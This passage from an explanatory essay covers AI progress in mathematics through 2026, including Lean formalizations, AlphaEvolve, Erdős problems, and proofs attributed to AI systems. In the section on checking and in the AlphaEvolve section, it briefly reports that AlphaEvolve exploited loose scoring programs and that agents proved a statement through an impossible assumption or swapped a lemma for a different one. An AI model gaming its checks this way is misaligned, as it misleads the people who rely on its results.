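2. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that a certain system of symmetries attached to the curve doesn't break down into smaller ones.
3. Wiles's method shows that the curve is modular, which means that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
4. A theorem of Ken Ribet shows that there must then be a matching modular form of a particularly simple kind, called level 2.
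5. No such form exists, so neither does the solution.

Each of the middle steps took thousands of theorems. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, in 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's model generated about six billion tokens.

According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that two members of Columbia University's DAPLab built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements, so an agent can see what needs proving next and which results it can reuse. It stores statements and proofs in separate files so that Lean doesn't have to reprocess a long proof whenever another theorem relies on it. The graph does much the same job as a human-written blueprint, but the agents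 wrote and revised it themselves.

Agents usually checked that a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. They were worse at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

People wrote only one line of Lean during the run, the statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose Columbia group builds Prove2Me, occasionally set priorities, such as by asking for Mazur's theorem to be done soon. But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. They used Mathlib and the published proof, took their opening steps from the blueprint of Buzzard's project, and adapted 106 files from that project and another on Fermat's Last Theorem.

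Buzzard, whom Anthropic asked to examine the result, called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" that others could build on. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also thought it revealed nothing about mathematics itself. These views are compatible because mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true and why. Most of the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, so making it a shared resource will take more work.

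### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. A cube, for example, has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and doing one after another always gives one of the 24. Finite groups are built from simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles. Estimates of its length range from about 10,000 to 15,000 pages, according to Scientific American.

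Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean version on 26 October. Dozens of agents produced its 43.1 million lines in 24 days. People played a larger part than in Anthropic's run, because Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents throughout. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list 31 contributors and show the initial blueprint they gave the agents. The blueprint divided the proof into about a hundred milestones, which Huxiu says the system split into some 380 smaller tasks.

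The work exposed many mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing assumptions. Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains the result for non-specialists.

Every finite simple group that is not cyclic contains an involution, an element other than the identity that undoes itself when applied twice. Group theorists learn a lot about a group *G* by studying the centralizer *C*(*t*) of an involution *t*, which is the set of elements that give the same result whether applied before or after *t*. *O*(*G*) is the largest normal subgroup of *G* with an odd number of elements, where a subgroup is normal if conjugating it by any element of *G* leaves it unchanged. *G* is unbalanced if *O*(*C*(*t*))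 is not contained in *O*(*G*) for some involution *t*.

The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form an unbalanced group *G*. Let *t* swap cards 1 and 2. Its centralizer *C*(*t*) consists of the rearrangements that keep those two cards in the first two places, in either order, and rearrange the other three in any way. Cycling cards 3, 4 and 5 generates a normal subgroup of *C*(*t*) with three elements, so *O*(*C*(*t*)) has three elements. But *O*(*G*) has only one, because the only normal subgroup of odd size in *G* is the trivial one, which contains just the identity.

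The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups, and the full classification depends on it. John Walter's 1986 proof, which other mathematicians had cited and built on, relied on an assertion that turned out 40 years later to be false. Huxiu gives the counterexample as PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements.

The theorem itself is true. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and used Solomon's 1976 research to prove a small new result, "preservation of simple tops", that closed the gap. The humans and the AI produced the result together, so it is hard to say how much credit each deserves.

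### How much faster AI is at formalization

The table below compares the projects. The human figure for the classification is a rough calculation from Hales's 2008 estimate that one textbook page took about a week to formalize.

| Result | People working by hand | With AI | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | About 20 work-years | | 500,000 |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | About 3 weeks, by a group | | |
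| Fermat's Last Theorem | Five-year project, unfinished | 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 300 work-years, at a week per page | 24 days | 43.1 million |

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the ratio of five years to 11 days is about 165. But five years was the plan for a small project, while the 11 days involved dozens of agents running day and night, with access to two years of work from Buzzard's project. The classification figure has similar problems. If all 31 of Axiom's contributors had worked on each of the 24 days, the total would be about two years of one person's time, without counting preparation. Even so, these adjustments are far too small to close the gap.

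The formalization of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture allows a fairer comparison because one project used both ways of working. The theorem is that a set containing a unit line segment in every direction must be fully three-dimensional. From May to early September 2026, mathematicians used Numina Fuse, a system designed for people to review what its agents write. In the project's last two weeks, one contributor completed the formalization by directing a group of Claude agents outside Fuse. Asher and colleagues estimate that these agents wrote up to 25,000 new lines a day, compared with about 10,000 for a single Fuse session on other problems. They also estimate that an engineer reading 10,000 lines a day would need two months to read the whole Kakeya project. Reading Axiom's code at that rate would take almost 12 years.

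These ratios measure how fast AI can check known results, not how fast it can discover new ones. Someone formalizing a published proof knows that the theorem is true, which definitions are useful and what order to prove things in. Wiles knew none of this for certain, and generations of mathematicians had tried other approaches and failed. The agents did have to find many small arguments, and sometimes a shorter proof, but they always had a published proof to guide them. The human figures also partly reflect how few people worked on formalization.

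Faster checking can speed up research, but under Amdahl's law it can save at most the time that checking used to take.

### What a successful check leaves open

A reader who hears that Lean has accepted a proof still needs to know whether the formal statement is the right one. Buzzard's own example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false. In Lean, the natural numbers `ℕ` include 0, so the first line below fails when *x*, *y* and *z* are all 0. The second line adds the missing assumptions:

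```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
∀ x y z n : ℕ, 0 < x → 0 < y → 0 < z → 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the first line. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. In the Kakeya project, one proposition assumed that a family of tubes exactly filled a flat box, which is impossible. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so an agent proved the proposition without doing any of the intended mathematics. Claude Fable 5.1 noticed the problem after earlier reviews had missed it. In another case, an agent that couldn't prove a lemma replaced it with a stronger, unprovable statement, and a mathematician caught the change.

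Errors like these are common when nobody reviews the statements. Asher and colleagues cite a study that tested translations of 227 university textbook statements. For one agent, the share of translations that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share judged faithful. They also report that experts looking through Atlas, a library Meta's agents built from whole textbooks, took only hours to find theorems that assumed what they were supposed to prove. A language model had given one empty argument full marks for faithfulness.

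A person can check that a short theorem is stated correctly by reading it. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. In November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition could easily leave a real simple group off the list and make the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, since the theorem would be true but worthless if, for example, one family accidentally included every group.

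Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, though a casual reader might assume it did.

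A proof of the right statement may still rely on assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. These axioms let mathematicians treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, treat related objects as equal, and choose an element from any nonempty collection. The Comparator tool checks a proof against a trusted statement and a list of permitted axioms, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory. Anthropic used it to confirm that its theorem matched Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem and needed only the standard axioms.

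Checking which axioms a proof uses doesn't reveal assumptions written into the theorem. The Kakeya team's main result originally had the form "if this estimate holds, then the Kakeya conjecture is true". Its proof used only the standard axioms, but it did not yet prove the conjecture. Another team had formalized the missing estimate, and combining the two results removed the assumption.

A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that an AI can change an argument during translation until Lean accepts it. It finds that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. It also proves that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case. That theorem has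 little bearing on ordinary papers, but the practical warning is sound. In Axiom's project, Lean confirmed the Unbalanced Group Theorem even though its published proof was wrong. Such a mismatch doesn't matter if the goal is only to know whether a theorem is true, but someone still has to check the written proof if people are going to learn from it.

The final concern is bugs in the checker, which became pressing after the false Collatz "disproof" of July 2026. Lean's main defence is to run independent checkers, but Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Within days, an AI specialised in cybersecurity found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. These came from a deliberate search for bugs, so they don't show how often such errors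 affect real proofs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked.

In October, Lean's developers released con-leche, a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness, written by Claude under Joachim Breitner's supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that this proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself. The proof still assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it. Bugs could also remain in the software that turns con-leche into a working program, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another programming language. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

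The size of AI-written proofs makes this checking harder. When Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines, the computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura warns that the current way of running independent checkers can't handle the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

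## From contest problems to open research problems

Unlike contest problems and published theorems, open problems come with no assurance that a proof exists. In 2025, most of AI's progress on open problems was on those where a program could score each attempted solution.

### AlphaEvolve and problems that a program can score

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves computer programs through a kind of artificial evolution. A mathematician supplies a simple starting program and a second program that scores the results, and AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

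1. It picks earlier programs from a database, mostly good ones, with some others for variety.
2. A Gemini model reads them, along with their scores, and proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring program runs the new version and scores what it produces.
4. Promising versions join the database, and the rest drop out.

One of AlphaEvolve's first results concerned the kissing number, which is how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. For coins on a table, the answer is six. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 balls, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. A program can confirm this by measuring the distances between the balls. But showing that 594 is impossible would take a proof.

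AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that 2 × 2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49. Nobody had improved on 49 for complex numbers in 56 years, among methods that also work block by block on larger matrices.

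In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several. It often worked better when it evolved a program to search for a good mathematical object than when it evolved the object directly.

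AlphaEvolve was also very good at exploiting flaws in the scoring programs. One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner is the same distance from four others. The scorer accepted distances that agreed to many decimal places, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same spot. The mathematicians had to make the scorer stricter and start again. AlphaEvolve did poorly on some problems in analytic number theory, where it failed to use the structure of the primes even with hints.

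Google used three systems in sequence on one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, over finite number systems. AlphaEvolve found a construction, Gemini Deep Think proved that it worked in general, and AlphaProof wrote the proof in Lean.

AlphaEvolve needs a score that rises as a solution improves, so that it can keep small gains and build on them. Lean does not provide such a score because it only accepts or rejects a proof. AlphaEvolve's results are therefore good evidence about problems whose solutions can be scored this way, but much weaker evidence about the rest of mathematics.

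### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and records which ones are open. They range from famous conjectures to passing remarks that few people have worked on.

In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems, when it had actually found existing papers that solved them. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The vice president deleted the post. The searches added no new mathematics, but they were still useful because a solution can go unnoticed for decades in a paper about something else.

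Real solutions followed within weeks, though the first ones needed careful reading. In November, Harmonic's Aristotle produced a Lean proof of problem 124 as stated on the website, but that version was easier than the question Erdős and his co-authors had asked in an earlier paper.

A more convincing case came in January 2026 with problem 728, which AI solved more or less on its own, in Tao's judgment. The problem concerns factorials (*n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). If *a* + *b* = *n*, then *a*! × *b*! always divides *n*!. The problem asks how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* if *a*! × *b*! only has to divide *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. For example, 2! × 3! = 12 divides 4! × 1! = 24, although 2 + 3 exceeds 4 by one. Erdős asked whether the excess could be as large as a multiple of log *n* when *a* and *b* are both sizeable fractions of *n*.

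The proof sets *a* = *m*, *b* = *m* + *k* and *n* = 2*m*. The condition then becomes that the binomial coefficient C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*), which holds for many values of *m*. GPT-5.2 found the argument and Aristotle formalized it in Lean. People still had to work out what Erdős had meant, because the original wording allowed trivial answers.

Solving such problems doesn't require a professional mathematician to guide the model. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, solved one with a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve it. The model used a method nobody had thought to use on this problem, and experts believe the method may have other uses.

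### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about 2*n* pairs, because most points have four neighbours one unit away and every pair involves two points. A finer grid gives more pairs. If one unit equals five grid steps, most points have four neighbours five steps away along a row or column, and eight more that are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 neighbours, or about 6*n* pairs.

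In general, the number of neighbours depends on how many ways one can write the squared distance, measured in grid steps, as a sum of two squares.

| Squared distance | Prime factors | Neighbours of each point | Pairs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 | 2*n* |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 4*n* |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 | 8*n* |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 | 16*n* |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 | 32*n* |

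Each new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours, but it also lengthens the distance, which requires a bigger grid. Because the primes keep getting larger, each doubling requires more points than the last. The number of neighbours grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, even *n*^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

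OpenAI's model found arrangements that do. For some fixed number *c* greater than zero, they contain at least *n*^(1+*c*) pairs, however large *n* gets.

The doubling in the grid comes from complex numbers. The prime 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), where *i* is the square root of −1, and each choice of factor gives a different direction. The model's construction uses larger number systems, in which a single prime splits into many more factors, giving many more choices. The points of such a system naturally lie in a space with many dimensions, but one can choose steps between them that have length 1 in every coordinate plane. Projecting the points onto one of these planes therefore preserves those unit distances.

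Some made-up figures show why this beats the grid. Suppose that enlarging the number system by one degree multiplies the number of points by a million and the number of neighbours by only two. After *d* enlargements there are *n* = 1,000,000^*d* points, and each has 2^*d* neighbours, which is about *n*^0.05. This is a fixed power of *n* because each doubling of the neighbours multiplies the number of points by the same factor, whereas in the grid that factor keeps rising. The difficulty is finding infinitely many number systems for which the factor stays fixed, and a theory that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed in the 1960s provides them.

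Mathematicians outside OpenAI checked the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Gowers said the model had used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, but he thought no person should get credit for the solution itself. The model's achievement was to connect a question about dots on a page with a distant part of number theory. The question and the number theory were both already in the literature, and connecting them is a task well suited to a model trained on nearly all of that literature.

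### August to October 2026

Results then came too quickly for mathematicians to absorb them. The main announcements between May and the end of November were these:

| Date | Announced by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI | Unit distance conjecture disproved |
| 1 August | OpenAI | Ten results at once |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Partial result on the zeros of the zeta function |
| 23 August | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | The six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure |
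| September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes problem solved |
| 6 October | OpenAI | 706 results at once |
| 26 October | OpenAI | Three results, including a faster algorithm for 3-SAT |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | Stronger solution to Navier–Stokes |
| 20 November | Alpöge, working with Claude | Riemann hypothesis proved |

The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts smooth must stay smooth forever, or whether the equations that describe it can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. Understanding AI, the newsletter that Williams writes for, reported that OpenAI had spent millions to solve it.

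Alpöge and Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, were close behind, working on a rival proof. Quanta Magazine reported that in August they had already shown that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can develop a singularity. The Navier–Stokes problem might therefore have been solved soon without OpenAI's model, but Alpöge uses Claude heavily, so this doesn't tell us how long people would have needed without AI.

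Mathematicians call OpenAI's October release "The Drop". It was far larger than any earlier release, and checking it is a lot of work. Buzzard found that the Lean code for some of the papers was incomplete. More than 400 others came with no Lean code, so someone has to read them.

A long list of solved problems is also weak evidence of how often the models fail. A better measure is First Proof, which gives AI systems a fixed set of research-level questions. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten questions in the second batch right. That was in June, before most of the results in the table. AI could therefore already answer many of the questions that come up in a mathematician's work, but a mathematician who relied on it would have been wrong about a third of the time.

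In *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, Mackenzie (2026) describes how OpenAI beat a new human record related to the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is false". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but even the best took about 1.3 times as long for each added variable.

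Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, some such factor is unavoidable. Better algorithms might lower it from 1.3 to 1.2 or 1.1, but they could never reach 1. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time is 2^o(*n*), which means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

A running time of 2^√*n* is an example of what this allows, though it isn't the new algorithm's running time. With 400 variables, 1.3ⁿ is about 10⁴⁵, while 2^√*n* is 2²⁰, or about a million. The example also shows why the result doesn't settle whether P equals NP. A faster 3-SAT algorithm would settle that only if its running time were bounded by a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³ or *n*¹⁰, and 2^√*n* eventually overtakes any such power.

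OpenAI released a machine-checked Lean proof with the result, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. By that account, Claude found it ten days before OpenAI's release, so it couldn't have copied the algorithm from there.

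The immediate effect was that many proofs no longer show that a problem is hard, because they assume the hypothesis or a stronger version of it that was disproved at the same time. For example, computer scientists had used the stronger version to argue that nobody could find a much faster way to count the edits separating two long strings of text. That argument no longer works, but its failure doesn't provide a faster method. The new algorithm's guarantee also covers only very large formulas, and such guarantees often mean little for the sizes that people use in practice.

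### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and encodes the prime numbers. Some of its zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, are easy to find. The hypothesis says that all the others have a real part of ½, so they lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this would give the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

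There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. Each zero of the Riemann zeta function contributes a wave to the error, and the real part of the zero determines how fast the wave grows. If every real part is ½, the error at one million can't exceed about 550. A zero with a real part above ½ would allow much larger errors for larger numbers.

Claude's first serious attempt failed. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an unreleased version tried to prove the hypothesis and instead improved a related result, raising the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. TechSpot reported that the work used 60 copies of Claude and that the human input was mostly encouragement. The number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from such methods to the hypothesis itself, and Scientific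 American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution. Both were reasonable judgements of that method, but the successful proof three months later took a different route.

It started from a version of the hypothesis that mathematicians had proved long ago, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's proof of an important case builds a polynomial that vanishes many times at each of the points being counted. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at every point, there can be at most ten points. To make a polynomial vanish repeatedly at a point, one also makes its derivatives vanish there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody knew how to carry the argument over to them.

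According to Alpöge, the two of them first combined two ideas in a simplified setting, and Alpöge then found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude did most of the technical work from there. Its boldest suggestion was to imitate repeated vanishing with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links, each corresponding to one repeat.

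*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the finished argument into three parts:

1. The chains of theta lifts, with other tools from number theory, give an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The limit is only slightly larger than √*x*, and it holds throughout windows that start at arbitrarily large numbers *Y* and run to *Y*^1.5.
2. A zero to the right of the line would leave a trace in those windows that the limit rules out, so no such zero exists.
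3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first part. The same method proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which determine, for example, how evenly the primes are distributed among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the work took just under six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. It began with a determinant argument from a competitor's model, which OpenAI had published in The Drop. By mid-October, OpenAI had also proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

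According to Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent ones, needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Alpöge had planned since student days to work on the problem and had studied every tool that seemed relevant. But Alpöge admits to having little mastery of some of the mathematics Claude used, and says Claude was far ahead near the end. The only detailed account of who did what comes from Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, so the exact division of labour is uncertain.

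No one has to take the proof's correctness on trust. Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined long before. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, including con-leche and a second checker with a proof of its own correctness, con-ron.

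Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the independent checker nanoda accepted the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind them.

### Twelve years by hand

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Maria Masullo aims to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis for an even wider class of functions. Masullo wrote the draft without AI, and began the work about 12 years earlier as a graduate student at Stanford under Brian Conrad.

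Masullo's proof is not finished, so the ratio of twelve years to six weeks, about a hundred to one, doesn't show that AI made the research a hundred times faster. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026) reports that readers using AI found problems within about eight hours. One key calculation may be wrong, and one inference doesn't hold. The part that should reach the final conclusion contains only placeholder text, and the central theorem is neither stated nor proved. Masullo knew the draft had many errors and had wanted about another year to fix them. Conrad says it is undergoing major revision.

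If the draft can't be repaired, the human time for this proof is unknown, so the ratio has no meaning. If it can, 12 years is still too low for the human side, since the work is continuing. Six weeks is also too low for the AI side, because it leaves out Alpöge's years of preparation, the earlier months of work with Claude and whatever OpenAI spent on the results Alpöge used. Masullo was also trying to write something people could read, which Alpöge has yet to do.

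The time AI saved in checking is easier to see. Conrad had been reading the manuscript closely for months before its release, and readers using AI reported specific faults the day it was released. Conrad may well have known about some of these faults, and hundreds of curious people were looking at once, but taking hours instead of months is still a large saving on a job that few mathematicians have time for.

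### Proofs that nobody can yet read

Alpöge published no paper. A four-page note sketches the argument, but experts can't follow it. One expert told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. The note mentions a written version of more than 250,000 pages. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that Alpöge later called this number a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Landymore describes many of OpenAI's proofs as similarly long and hard to understand.

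This matters because mathematicians want to learn more from a proof than that the theorem is true. Most of them already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and hundreds of papers explore what follows from it. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, a reporter recalls asking mathematicians at a Harvard workshop in October 2024 whether they minded if a computer solved their favourite problem. They didn't, as long as they could read the proof. Tao said in March 2026 that people prize the hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between old kinds. Williams reports that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains either.

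The length was the easiest problem to fix. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. The theorems are identical, and six checkers accepted the short version. This suggests that much of the original was unnecessary, as Alpöge had predicted, and that AI can shorten AI-written proofs.

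Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It explains how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, but it reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements and doesn't fully prove any of them. Finding the proof took about six weeks and checking it took a day, but Williams expects mathematicians to spend months working out what it means.

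The rules about credit are also unsettled. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, asks authors to disclose their use of AI and says that credit and responsibility belong to people. OpenAI has put no human names on its results since the unit distance disproof. Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers, requires contributors to state how much of the text AI wrote and how much they understand. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some help from AI, and the share that used it is probably higher.

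### What has not fallen

Several of the seven Millennium Prize problems were still open in late November 2026. Yam News (November 2026) lists P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem as open. OpenAI had published partial results on Hodge and on Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer.

P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Specialists disagree about how close an answer is. After several AI results in the field, Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), sees no good approach and doesn't expect to live to see a proof by a person or a machine. The problem needs no experiments, and a proof would be as easy to check in Lean as a proof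 of the Riemann hypothesis, so neither advantage is enough by itself.

The search for complicated elliptic curves shows a different limit. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and number theorists look for solutions in whole numbers or fractions. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000, which is another solution, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions needed to produce all the others in this way, apart from a finite number of special ones. This curve has rank 1.

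Curves of high rank are extremely hard to find. The last human advance in the record, to 29, took 18 years, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. In September 2026, Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that it beat the human record in days. By November, AI-assisted searches had reached 32.

Three steps in a few months is very fast by human standards. But Quanta's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) points out that the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI has extended this method, not replaced it. The deeper question is whether ranks have an upper limit, and no number of record curves can prove that they don't.

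## What forecasters expected and what happened

Most people who gave a date or probability for these results expected them later than they came. The table compares forecasts with outcomes, and includes some forecasts that were right or that overestimated the speed of progress. Superforecasters are people with strong records of predicting many kinds of events. MATH is a set of competition problems with short answers.

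| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize contest, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | 50.3% | Far too slow |
| Prize contest, 2021 | Just over 50% on MATH in June 2025 | Over 97% on a 500-question subset | Too slow |
| Alexander Wei, 2021 | 30% on MATH by July 2025 | Over 97% on the same subset | Far too slow |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021 | At least a 16% chance of IMO gold by the end of 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
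| Paul Christiano, 2021 | Under an 8% chance of IMO gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Paul Christiano, 2021 | 4% chance that AI solves an IMO's hardest problem by 2025 | Not solved | Right |
| Jacob Steinhardt, July 2022 | 59% chance of more than 69.6% on MATH in June 2023 | 69.6% | Slightly too fast |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of IMO gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Far too slow |
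| Subject experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of IMO gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Survey, around the end of 2024 | 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Right |
| Small prediction market | 59% chance of at least 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Too fast |
| Manifold traders, July 2025 | 45% chance of IMO gold in 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Near even |
| Daniel Litt, July 2025 | AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis not clearly in sight | Proved in November 2026 | No date to score |
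| Benjamin Todd | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Far too slow |
| Superforecasters | 10% chance of another Millennium problem solved by the end of 2026 | Two solved by November | Too slow |
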